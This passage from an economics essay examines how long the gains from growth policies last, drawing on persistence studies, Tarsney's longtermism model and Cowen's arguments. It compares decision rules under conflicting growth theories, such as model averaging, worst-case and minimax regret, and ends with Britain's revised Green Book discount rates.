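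In Sala-i-Martin's regressions, extra growth fades much more slowly, at 1.8% a year, as a country approaches its long-run path. That rate is for a policy that stays in force, while the 8% rate already includes the effect of repeal, because governments changed many of their policies between the decades compared.

Fast growth seems to last longer than slow growth. Pritchett and Summers estimated that, since 1980, a country growing one percentage point faster than average kept, on average, 0.44 points of its lead over the next decade, while a country growing one point slower kept only 0.07 points of its deficit. But the difference had disappeared in the most recent data, and may have been specific to that period.

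### Keeping the income already gained

A country loses what it gained during a period of fast growth only if its growth later falls below average for a while. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since the 1950s in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. A country that grows at 6.9% for nine years instead of 2% ends up about 50% richer than it would have been, and the typical country on the list then kept that gain.

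Of the 21 growth episodes that had ended by 2010, ten were followed by growth below 2%, and income shrank afterwards in Gabon, Jordan and Ecuador. Brazil grew at 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, then had almost no growth in income per person for 22 years. Since the rest of the world kept growing, Brazil lost much of its relative gain.

But differences in income between countries are far more stable than differences in growth. Easterly and his co-authors report a correlation of 0.92 between countries' incomes in 1960 and 1988. For 28 countries with longer records, the correlation between their income rankings in 1870 and 1988 was 0.82. If we treat these figures like the growth correlations, income gaps fade by only 0.2% to 0.3% a year.

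That is probably too optimistic for a gain produced by a single policy. Income gaps last partly because their causes last. Switzerland would probably become rich again if something made it poor, since it would still have its schools, courts and neighbours. A country that became richer because of one reform has nothing similar to restore the gain once the reform is gone.

How much of a gain remains after repeal also depends on the form it takes. The machines and buildings left by an investment subsidy wear out, unlike the discoveries left by a research programme. Once the subsidy ends and saving returns to its old rate, income in the Solow model drifts back towards its old path, and Sala-i-Martin's estimates again suggest that about 1.8% of the remaining gap closes each year.

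### Effects that last for centuries

Some economists claim to have found effects that last much longer than any of these. They have traced the quality of modern institutions to the death rates of European settlers, slow development in Africa to the slave trade, poverty in parts of Peru to colonial boundaries, and support for the Nazis to medieval pogroms. If events several centuries ago still shape incomes and attitudes today, loss rates must sometimes be very low, because an effect with a 1% yearly chance of ending has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

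The main evidence in this literature is a strong statistical relationship between a place's past and its present. Researchers measure its strength with the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Chance alone should produce a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5, which would be very hard to get by luck or by trying many regressions.

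Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how such values can arise when there is no effect at all. Neighbouring places resemble each other. If one town in southern Italy is poor, the next town probably is too, so a hundred towns contain much less independent information than a hundred coin tosses. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Both values varied smoothly over the map, but they were unrelated to each other. With standard errors that ignored the resemblance between neighbours, 38% of the simulations produced a t-statistic above 2 and 8% produced one above 4.

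They then re-examined one main regression from each of 30 persistence studies in leading journals. Allowing for broad geographical patterns, such as differences between world regions, made 11 of the 30 results statistically insignificant. They also replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that had the same geographical pattern. A sound method should find a significant effect of noise 5% of the time, but in the median study the original method found one 27% of the time.

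After correcting for both problems, Conley and Kelly found that only 2 of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and 2 more at the 10% level. In two thirds of the studies, the effect in at least one area was the opposite of the overall result. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) had already found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects in 25 such studies by more than half.

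Conley and Kelly stress that they haven't disproved any of these studies. The effects of the distant past may be as large as the original researchers believe, but the available data can't show whether they are. Even a real effect can be hard to detect with the corrected methods, because they divide the map into as few as four large regions.

Even if every result were sound, we would struggle to estimate a loss rate from them, because economists write papers about medieval events that still seem to matter and seldom about the thousands that left no trace. To estimate how often effects survive, we would need a list of past events chosen without knowing which ones had lasting effects. Freitas-Groff had something like this for referendums, but nobody has such a list for the past five centuries.

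### Tarsney's model

Longtermists need effects that last even longer. Tarsney asks how long the effects must last, using the model introduced earlier, in which the risk of events that cancel an action's effect works like a discount rate.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered diseases. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so $1 million spent on them would save about 333 lives. Counting 30 years of healthy life for each gives a benchmark of 10,000 years.

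Tarsney estimates the chance that the research makes a difference by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the chance comes to two in a hundred trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. The model includes only benefits that arise at least a thousand years from now.

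After that, "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference. A negative event destroys a civilisation that the research had saved, while a positive one replaces a civilisation that had died out, for instance if another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere.

The result depends mostly on how often such events happen and on whether people settle other stars. In the model, if people stay on Earth, civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, about as much as today. If they spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, the population grows by 300 million for each star they reach. The table compares the research with the health spending, which is set to 1.

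| Yearly rate of nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If people settle the stars, the research is the better choice when the yearly rate is below 0.0135%, or about one event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the rate must be below 0.0000012%, or about one every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the higher threshold plausible but uncertain, and the lower one extremely demanding.

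Uncertainty about the rate changes the conclusion, for the same reason that averaging over loss rates gave such large values earlier. Suppose interstellar settlement has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a rate of 0.0001% or less has another one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance of both is one in a million, but that possibility alone makes the research 47 times as good as the health spending. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of simulated minds raises that multiple to about 160 billion.

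Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone who ignored them would choose the vitamin supplements. On more optimistic assumptions, the choice would change only if we ignored probabilities of up to about 10⁻⁸, which is still very small. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people who simply maximise expected value, but that others have a reason to doubt it.

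### How a growth policy differs

Growth policies, which Tarsney leaves out of the model, start producing benefits immediately, whereas the extinction research produces none for a thousand years. Their gains therefore don't have to last nearly as long for the policies to be worthwhile. Even at a loss rate of 5%, our running example needs only a 2.5% chance of working to be worthwhile.

A lower loss rate also raises the value of the two policies by different amounts. Dividing the rate by ten makes the extinction research about ten times as valuable if people stay on Earth, and up to 10,000 times as valuable if they settle the stars. It makes a permanent growth boost a hundred times as valuable under logarithmic utility. The case for growth can still depend on unlikely futures where gains last thousands of years, but less easily than the case for extinction research.

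On the other hand, the events that can cancel a growth policy are much more common. A legislature can quickly repeal a tax reform, and a neighbouring country can copy it within a decade. Tarsney makes a similar point about reforms to institutions and social values, which are easier to undo, or to achieve later, than human survival. A rate suited to extinction is therefore not suitable for an economic reform.

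### Cowen's worry about mean reversion

This evidence bears on what Cowen considers the weakest point of *Stubborn Attachments*, the possibility that progress reverts to the mean. He could reply that the evidence for mean reversion concerns growth rates, not income. Most countries that grew very fast went on to grow at the ordinary rate from a higher level, so they kept the gain. This is a good answer to the worry that progress is temporary, but it implies a higher level of income without faster long-run growth, and Cowen's strongest claims require the income gap to keep widening.

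Another reply is that the richest countries have grown steadily. Pritchett and Summers note that a forecaster who knew only Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth rate around that time, 1.9% a year, could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1% by extending that rate for a century. Denmark clearly didn't revert to its 1910 level. But it also returned to the same growth path after a depression and a German occupation, and if the effects of such large shocks faded, the effects of good policies might fade as well. Pritchett and Summers add that the forecast worked because Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, and that we call countries "leading" partly because their growth lasted.

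Cowen could also say that the gains don't have to last forever. His version of the overtaking criterion requires a lead of perhaps fifty or two hundred years. If the yearly risk of losing everything is 0.5%, a gain has a 61% chance of lasting a century, which is long enough to matter a lot. If the risk is 2%, the chance is 13.5%, so this reply works only if the risk is low.

His best reply may be that he asks for *sustainable* growth, which already tells governments to care about what could end it. But taking this seriously would change their priorities. When a permanent boost can disappear completely, doubling its size doubles the policy's value, while halving the loss rate quadruples it. A government that accepts the worry should often prefer protecting past gains to growing faster, which makes his principle sound more like one of stability than of growth.

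None of the evidence on growth rates can rule out the most serious version of the worry, a decline that affects the whole world at once, because the correlations only compare countries with one another. We have only one world history to study, and it contains a single period of sustained modern growth, which has not ended.

### A range for the loss rate

Since the boost can end without destroying past gains, we need separate rates for each. Let λ₁ be the rate at which the boost ends or fades, λ₂ the rate at which past gains erode, and λ₃ the yearly chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. With logarithmic utility and no pure time preference, the policy's total value if it works is

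Δ/[(λ₁ + λ₃)(λ₂ + λ₃)].

The table gives three sets of values for our running example, from the most favourable to the least.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost ends or fades (λ₁) | 0.9% | 2.7% | 8% |
| Past gains erode (λ₂) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Catastrophe (λ₃) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Total utility gain if the policy works | 52 | 6.0 | 0.46 |
| Lowest p that justifies 1% of one year's consumption | 0.02% | 0.17% | 2.2% |
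| Lowest p that justifies the ten-year sacrifice | 4.3% | 37% | none |

Only the 0.9% figure directly measures how long policies last, and it comes from American referendums. Using it alone assumes the boost continues at full strength while the policy is in force. The middle value also allows for the boost fading at 1.8% a year, and the 8% comes from the growth correlations.

The values for past gains are inferred from differences in income between countries. The lowest value suits discoveries and lasting institutions, the highest suits machines and buildings, and the 0.5% between them is a guess.

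All the values for catastrophe are guesses. The 0.1% is Stern's allowance for extinction. The 0.7% comes from the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that humanity had even odds of surviving the century. That was the most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knew of. Most of the other estimates Tarsney cites imply at least 0.01% a year.

The total gain depends least on the guesses about catastrophe. Starting from the middle column, moving λ₃ across its whole range changes the total gain from 7.2 to 2.5. Doing the same with λ₂ changes it from 12 to 1.9, and with λ₁ from 17 to 2.1. The largest uncertainty is therefore whether the boost lasts as long as the policy does, and the main theories of growth disagree about that.

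## How should conflicting theories of growth be weighed against each other?

Economists disagree about whether a boost to growth can last. Cowen argued in 2007 against judging every policy only by the theory with the best evidence. In the increasing-returns theory, a gain or loss today keeps compounding, and he thought that possibility should carry considerable weight even when another theory gives the better forecast. Often the most we can say is that a policy has some chance of changing the growth rate, and that if it doesn't, it will change only the level of income.

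### A small chance of a permanent boost

Suppose a reform has a 10% chance of permanently adding one percentage point to growth and a 90% chance of raising income once by 1%. The table shows each gain multiplied by its probability.

| Year | From the possible growth effect | From the possible level effect | Share from the growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 0.9% | 95% |
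| 500 | 1,474% | 0.9% | 99.9% |

An economist who used only the more likely theory would miss about half of the reform's expected gain in year 10 and nearly all of it in year 500. Cowen's point also holds when there is a substantial risk of losing the gains. With logarithmic utility and a 2% yearly chance that everything disappears, the unlikely growth effect still provides 85% of the reform's total value. The level effect provides more than the growth effect only if the yearly chance of loss is above about 11%.

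Averaging incomes gives most weight to the highest growth rate. This is the reverse of Weitzman's result, in which averaging discount factors gives most weight to the lowest discount rate. Expected income grows as if the reform added 0.17 percentage points to growth over the first century, 0.55 over 500 years and 0.77 over a thousand.

Cowen instead described the reform's effect as an expected change in the growth rate, which is 10% of one point, or 0.1 points, as in our running example. A guaranteed boost of 0.1 points raises income by 65% after 500 years, far less than the 1,475% in the table. This is because every dollar counts equally in the larger figure, including those that go to people who are already 148 times as rich as they would have been.

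### How η changes which theory matters

We can account for how little those dollars add by asking what guaranteed percentage gain would be as good as the reform in a given year. This percentage depends on η but not on baseline growth.

| Year | η = 0 (expected income) | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 18% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 500 | 1,475% | 66% | 12% |

Cowen's description is right for logarithmic utility (η = 1), where only the average boost of 0.1 points and the small level effect matter. At η = 2, utility has a ceiling, so a 10% chance of limitless wealth is worth no more than a guaranteed gain of 11%. A higher η therefore makes the reform worth much less. But the unlikely theory provides most of the reform's value in year 500 in both cases (98% at η = 1 and 92% at η = 2), so the likelier theory is a poor guide to that value.

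A higher η matters more when the reform could do harm. Suppose the reform has a 10% chance of adding one percentage point to growth, a 5% chance of subtracting one, and an 85% chance of doing nothing. Expected income in year 500 is then almost 16 times what it would be without the reform, because the optimistic theory dominates the average. With logarithmic utility, only the average boost of 0.05 points matters, and the reform is as good as a certain 28% gain in income that year. At η = 2, it is as bad as a certain 88% loss, because the pessimistic theory dominates.

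To see why, let p be the chance of the boost, q the chance of the harm and y = exp(Δt) the ratio by which either would change income. At η = 2, the expected change in utility is proportional to

p(1 − 1/y) − q(y − 1).

The gain can never exceed p, but the loss grows as fast as y. The total becomes negative once y exceeds p/q. In our example p/q is 2, which y reaches after 69 years. If the chance of harm were only 1%, y would take 230 years to reach p/q.

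The pessimistic theory has less influence on the total over all years, because baseline growth makes people richer and reduces the weight on later losses. With growth of 2% and no pure time preference, a chance of losing one percentage point of growth counts three times as much as an equal chance of gaining one, so the reform is worthwhile if p is more than three times q. But if a reform could stop growth permanently, the possible loss would be unlimited, and any chance of it would outweigh every possible gain. Cowen cites Gollier's related finding that a chance of catastrophe can make money in the far future valuable enough to justify a discount rate of zero.

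Cowen rejects simply maximising the expected size of the economy. In a 2019 discussion of *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Eli Dourado asked him about a gamble with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilisation, which would increase wealth by 50% on average. Cowen replied that he would refuse to play "double or nothing" with the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49, because extinction deserves special weight, though he did not say how much. Setting η at 1 or above would explain the refusal, but it would also rule out even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, whatever the reward.

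### Callard's objection

In the same discussion, Cowen gave the example of a favourite growth policy with a 2% chance of being right and rivals with a 1% chance each. If the policies cost the same and would raise growth by the same amount if right, a government should choose the favourite even though it will probably fail. Cowen added that he was simplifying, and that the whole range of possible effects matters. For instance, a rival with a 1% chance of adding one percentage point to growth has five times the expected benefit of a favourite with a 2% chance of adding 0.1 points.

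The philosopher Agnes Callard thought this much ignorance undermined the argument. She compared helping people a thousand years from now to buying a present for a teenager you last saw as a toddler, except that you know far less about how those future people will live. If distant people count fully, the most important effects of a policy are also the ones we understand least. Callard took the book's message to be that we should leave the world more or less unchanged, since nobody can tell which actions would benefit distant people. She noted that Cowen's practical advice was mostly to work hard, protect existing institutions and follow common-sense morality.

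Cowen replied that nothing suggests present policies already maximise sustainable growth. For example, he would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, a shift neither major American party supports. He also argued that good institutions and rules are likely to help in many possible futures, so a government can improve them without knowing which one will happen. Dourado listed reforms he thought would clearly raise growth, including more housing in productive cities, more immigration and more basic research.

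Callard stated her objection most sharply after most of these replies, and Cowen did not answer it directly in his last contributions. She accepted his point that uncertainty need not stop us from acting, since his theory implies that we should prevent a nuclear war if we could. But she thought this was an exceptional case, and that his theory usually gives no such clear guidance.

Ignorance alone doesn't favour the status quo, because the effects of current policies a thousand years from now are also unknown. Callard's conclusion needs another premise, for instance that a change is more likely to do harm than good. Cowen comes close to providing one when he says that economists know more about what damages growth than about what raises it. A high η can also provide one, since at η = 2 a reform with equal chances of raising and lowering growth is worse than no reform, as long as it adds to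 existing uncertainty.

Uncertainty about long-run growth is a weaker argument against reforms with good evidence behind them. If removing severe distortions makes people richer within ten years, a government has a reason to remove them even if it knows nothing about the far future.

### One choice under three theories

So far we have given each theory a probability. We can see how much depends on that by imagining a government that can afford only one of two programmes. The first raises everyone's consumption by 5% for ten years, and everyone agrees it will work. The second is a growth policy whose effect depends on which of three theories is right. The table shows utility gains with η = 1, no pure time preference and a 2% chance each year that the growth policy's whole effect, good or bad, disappears.

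| | Permanent boost of 0.1 points | One-time gain of 1% | Backfires: one-time loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth policy | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sure benefit | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If the boost and the backfire each have a 10% chance, the growth policy is worth 0.60 on average and is the better choice. If the boost has a 5% chance and the backfire 15%, the policy is worth 0.45 and the government should take the sure benefit. The decision depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody knows well.

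### Averaging across models

Brock, Durlauf and West (2003), in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments*, argue that a government doesn't need to find the true model of the economy. It should value a policy under each model and average the results:

value of the policy = sum over models of (probability of the model, given the data) × (value under that model).

As in the growth regressions described earlier, models get more weight the better they fit the data, but those that fit less well can still affect the decision.

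Each model's starting probability is partly a matter of judgement. If four of five models are versions of the Solow theory and all five get equal weight, that theory starts with a probability of 80% because economists have written it down in more ways. Brock and colleagues reduce this problem by first assigning a probability to each theory, then dividing it among the ways of measuring that theory.

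They applied the method to a tariff cut, using 4,096 growth regressions that included different theories and measures. The estimated effect of tariffs on growth was negative in every regression, although some estimates were imprecise. Someone who cares only about the average effect would therefore support the cut under any of these models. On average, lowering tariffs by a tenth would have raised income in a typical sub-Saharan African country by a little over 1% between 1960 and 1985, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

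Conflicting theories are harder to average. Climate researchers often combine the forecasts of many models, a practice the economist Charles Manski criticises in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026). He argues that there is no compelling reason to give every model equal weight, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's admission that no generally reliable weighting method exists. In growth economics, economists can weight models by how well they fit the data, but revisions to the income data can change those weights drastically. The theories in our example may also fit the past equally well while disagreeing about what happens a century from now.

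Manski and his colleagues recommend decision rules that need no probabilities instead of averaging across models. Manski would not rely on a single favourite model either, since he objects to experts who each defend one prediction with unjustified confidence.

### Preparing for the worst

The simplest such rule judges each option by its worst possible result. In our example, the growth policy could lose 0.50 and the other programme always gains 0.49, so the government chooses the sure benefit. It would also choose to do nothing over the growth policy, since doing nothing carries no risk of loss. Rejecting every policy that might backfire would leave us close to Callard's status quo.

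Levine and Renelt applied a strict test called extreme bounds analysis to growth regressions. Brock and colleagues point out that this test amounts to the same rule, since a single unfavourable model is enough to reject a policy.

They propose a compromise for people who dislike not knowing the odds:

value = (1 − e) × average over models + e × result in the worst model.

This is ordinary averaging when e = 0 and the worst-case rule when e = 1. When a boost and a backfire each have a 10% chance, our government should choose the growth policy only if e is below about 10%.

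Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment that provides the psychological evidence for such caution. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. They also prefer the known urn when betting on black, so a belief that the other urn contains too few red balls can't explain their choices. Explaining the inconsistency doesn't remove the preference. But the experiment shows what people prefer when betting for themselves, and a government that acts for later generations may need a better reason to forgo a large expected gain.

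Brock and colleagues warn that the worst-case rule can make a policy choice depend on a very improbable model. In their own tariff study, for example, they initially gave a 50% probability to models in which growth in sub-Saharan Africa works differently from growth elsewhere, and the data reduced this to 1.4%. Yet if only those models are used, the effect of tariffs in Africa becomes so uncertain that a policymaker who demands a clear benefit would reject a tariff cut.

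The rule is more sensible when all the models are close to one we trust. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use it this way, as they explain in a VoxEU column. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: chance within a model, doubt about which known model is right, and the possibility that every known model is wrong in some unknown way. Investors who worry about all three fear that good growth will soon end and that bad growth will persist. In our terms, they assume a high loss rate for gains and a low one for losses.

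Hansen and Sargent deny that such caution leads to doing nothing. It often leads to policies that work reasonably well under many theories because they depend little on the details of any one. For example, our government might choose a version of the growth policy that it could easily reverse if incomes fell. Cowen's preference for good institutions has a similar justification.

### Minimising regret

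Under another rule, the government compares each possible result with what it could have achieved had it known the right theory. The difference is called regret, and the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the boost is real, a government that chose the sure benefit misses out on 2.50 − 0.49 = 2.01 units of utility. If the growth policy backfires, a government that chose it is 0.49 + 0.50 = 0.99 units worse off than it would have been with the sure benefit. The growth policy has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule the government should choose it. The rule needs no probabilities either, but it gives a missed gain the same weight as an equal loss.

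If a government could split the money, it would spend about two thirds of it on the growth policy, assuming benefits are proportional to spending. Its regret would then be 0.66 whether the boost was real or the policy backfired. *Minimax regret discounting* (Iverson, 2013) emphasises this balance between doing too little and doing too much when nobody knows the right discount rate. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applied minimax regret to several climate models and a range of discount rates. Its results pointed to a fairly low rate of 2%.

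Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the rule to 100 models of the climate and economy. They found the best emissions policy for each model, then calculated how it would perform if any of the others were right. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximises average well-being with all models weighted equally.

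The largest regrets arose when a policy cut emissions too slowly and warming turned out to do lasting damage to growth. On average, emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. Cowen's reasoning about increasing returns applies here, since a theory with permanent growth effects has the largest stakes and can determine the policy even if it is unlikely. But most of the temperature studies described earlier point to much smaller losses than that theory implies. A rule that doesn't use probabilities can only take this into account by removing the theory from the list.

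Part of the thirty-year difference may have another cause. Rennels and colleagues found that minimising average regret also ends emissions by 2050. If regret is measured in the same units as well-being, minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average well-being, so the two methods should agree when they use the same weights and list of policies. The gap between them must therefore come partly from the units or from the limited list of 100 policies.

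### Are we clueless about the long run?

We can use these rules only if we can list the possible effects and say how good they would be. The philosopher James Lenman doubted that we can. Small acts can change who meets whom and which children are born, and their effects spread through all later history. If the best act is the one with the best total consequences, we seem to have no idea which act is best.

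A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that large unknown effects don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. If we have no reason to think they favour one option, they cancel out of the comparison. On this view our government can ignore them and compare 0.60 with 0.49, as before. The reply adds that whether distant consequences matter is a separate question from whether we can predict them.

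Hilary Greaves accepts that reply only in some cases. We have no reason to expect that helping a stranger across the road will lead to a tyrant's birth rather than prevent it. With a major policy, however, we often have specific reasons for and against it and no good way to weigh them. Faster growth might fund better protection against disasters, for example, or speed up the development of dangerous weapons. Such reasons don't cancel out just because we can't compare them. Mogensen has argued that this problem may leave us unable to say which of two charities does more good, even when one is clearly better in the short run.

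We can represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of a boost is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and the chance of a backfire between 1% and 30%. The growth policy's expected value could then be anything from 0.22 to 0.89. Since the sure benefit of 0.49 lies within that range, we can't say either option is better.

Cowen (2006) replies in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue despite our ignorance. In our example, if the sure benefit were worth 1.0 instead of 0.49, it would be better for every probability in the range. He also replies that the objection requires complete ignorance of the major consequences, and that even a slight idea of them weakens it. In our example, the growth policy is better whenever its chance of a boost is at least half its chance of backfiring, so we don't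 need to know either probability precisely.

These replies work only if we have listed the important effects. Cowen considers the possibility that we can't know 99.9% of what determines whether an outcome is good. This ignorance doesn't matter if the missing effects are symmetrical, but if they include something like dangerous weapons, a precise estimate of the policy's effect on income could still leave us unsure whether to adopt it. The sure benefit has the same problem, because feeding people better today also changes the size and wealth of later generations.

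### Which rules work like discounting?

Averaging across theories can produce something like a discount rate, but the rate is rarely constant. In the earlier examples, a fixed chance that a policy works and an uncertain loss rate both implied a discount rate that falls as the horizon lengthens.

The worst-case rule gives a constant discount rate when the only uncertainty is how long a gain lasts. If the loss rate is between 0.1% and 5%, a cautious government assumes 5%, so a gain in year 100 gets less than 1% of its full weight. For a harm, the worst case is a loss rate of 0.1%, so damage in year 100 gets 90% of its weight. An ordinary discount rate would reduce both by the same proportion.

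The regret rule values a policy only relative to the alternatives. Suppose our government could also fund a third programme, worth 3 units if the growth policy would backfire and −1 otherwise. The growth policy's maximum regret would rise from 0.99 to 3.50, and that of the sure benefit from 2.01 to 2.51. The government would switch from the growth policy to the sure benefit, even though neither had changed and it would not choose the new programme. No single discount factor applied to the growth policy's gains could reproduce that switch. The 2% rate that DeCanio and colleagues found therefore depends on the set of climate policies they compared.

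Cluelessness is even less like discounting. A discount rate gives distant effects less weight, whereas someone who is clueless about those effects may think they matter more than anything else and still be unable to compare them.

### Acting on tiny probabilities

If a 10% chance can dominate a decision, can a one-in-a-million chance do so too? The table shows how likely a permanent one-percentage-point boost to growth must be to match a guaranteed 1% gain in income, when the two are compared one future year at a time.

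| Year | η = 0 (expected income) | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A government that maximised expected income in the year 3000 could base its policy on a growth effect with a chance of about one in two million. At η = 2, no growth effect with a chance below about 1% could outweigh the certain gain, however far ahead we looked. This limits the value of enormous gains but not the importance of losses, so at η = 2 a tiny chance of stopping growth forever could outweigh everything else.

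Pure time preference would also reduce the influence of these distant possibilities, but Cowen observes that such problems have sources other than a zero discount rate. Pascal's wager raises a similar problem by recommending belief in God on the grounds that even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. So does the theory that the universe is infinite, since any chance that it is true can make expected value infinite. Cowen sets a less formal limit, saying that his arguments apply best to outcomes within the range of current growth trajectories, which leaves out many of the most extreme possibilities.

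Ignoring every probability below some threshold would keep a government from basing policy on the most speculative theories, but it could also lead the government to reject a whole set of reforms when at least one would probably work. Suppose a hundred reforms each have a 0.9% chance of working, and the government ignores any reform with less than a 1% chance. It would reject all of them, even though there is about a 60% chance that at least one would work if their chances are independent. It therefore makes more sense to apply a threshold to the whole programme of reforms than to each reform separately.

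## How do real appraisals treat uncertain gains from growth?

Governments have to approve or reject projects even though economists don't agree on a theory of growth. They publish a discount rate, forecast each project's benefits, and decide which uncertainties to account for in the rate and which in the forecast. Britain and the United States have changed their rules since the start of 2025.

### Britain's new rate

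British officials appraise public spending with HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual that the Treasury last updated on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. The previous rate was 3.5% a year for the first thirty years. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), it comes from the Ramsey rule with an extra term, L, for catastrophic risk:

δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

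The discount rate fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, because the future values of these terms are uncertain. For projects lasting more than fifty years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. Excluding it raised the weight on a benefit a century away from 5.1% to 7.7%.

HM Treasury records complaints that the discount rate was unfair to large schemes whose benefits arrive far in the future. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), it listed "ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change" among the manual's failings and promised an independent review of the rate. The reviewers were the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, whose argument about combining expert opinions is discussed above.

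Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a discount rate of 3% in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed that rate in the Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). They will also review the rate every five years.

Freeman and Groom cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, in line with official forecasts and the last fifty years of British data, and raised η from 1 to 1.25. They then subtracted half a point for the chance of a rare economic disaster, which is a form of the precautionary effect. The result is a rate for benefits that carry no risk:

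0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They rounded this up to 2% because inflation-linked government bonds were yielding about that much, and their survey and foreign guidelines also supported this. The remaining 1% is a premium for risk.

They also recommended rates of 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, a slower decline than before. The old schedule relied on American interest rates. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to make the discount rate fall much. The decline comes almost entirely from the possibility of a lasting change in growth. Many of their survey respondents expected such a change, forecasting that growth would fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

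### Does the lower rate favour growth policies?

The cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of a fixed future sum, which seems to help anyone proposing a growth policy. Under the recommended schedule, £100 a century from now is worth £7.80 today, compared with £5.10 under the old one.

A growth policy, however, produces a proportional gain, and expected growth was cut by as much as the discount rate. Under the old figures, the value in pounds of a 1% gain grew at 2% a year and officials discounted it at 3.5%, so the gain lost about 1.5% of its value each year. Under the new figures, it grows at 1.5% and the discount rate is 3%, so the annual loss is still about 1.5%. The two schedules give nearly the same result up to year 75. After that, the recommended schedule gives slightly less weight to proportional gains, with a gain in year 100 weighted at 34% instead of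 37%.

The lower rate does help departments that were already forecasting slower growth. Freeman and Groom found that some departments used a discount rate based on 2% growth but forecast benefits based on slower growth. Under the old rates, with forecast growth of 1.5%, the same gain had a weight of only 23%.

Officials already know how to handle this problem, as their treatment of health shows. The Treasury used to discount health benefits at 1.5%, leaving out the wealth effect because a year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Freeman and Groom would instead let the money value of health rise by about 2% a year and discount it at the ordinary rate. They note that, with the old rates, the two methods give materially the same answer. An appraisal of a growth policy needs to let money values rise in the same way.

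### What belongs in the rate?

A standard British appraisal multiplies the expected benefit in each year by a discount factor. The chance that a project works, p, belongs in the expected benefit, and so does the chance that its benefits end early, but the old guidance was unclear about the second. Freeman and Groom write that people took the 1% for catastrophic risk in the discount rate to include human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". An analyst who expected a project to become obsolete couldn't tell how much of that risk the rate already covered.

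Suppose a discovery will be worth £100 million in 2126 if it is still in use, and each year there is a 1% chance that something replaces it and ends the benefit. It has a 37% chance of lasting the century, so its expected benefit is £37 million. If the analyst also adds one percentage point to the discount rate for the same risk, they count the risk twice, as if it were 2% a year. This reduces the £37 million to £14 million, even before any discounting for other reasons.

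Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% but having it cover only systematic risk, the kind that a project's beta measures. The forecast benefits would account for obsolescence instead. They note that an analyst can allow for systematic risk either by raising the discount rate or by replacing each risky benefit with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that would be just as good. Doing both would again be double counting.

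If part of the old 1% did stand for obsolescence, keeping the number at 1% means departments that now subtract obsolescence from their forecasts will make a larger total allowance for risk than before.

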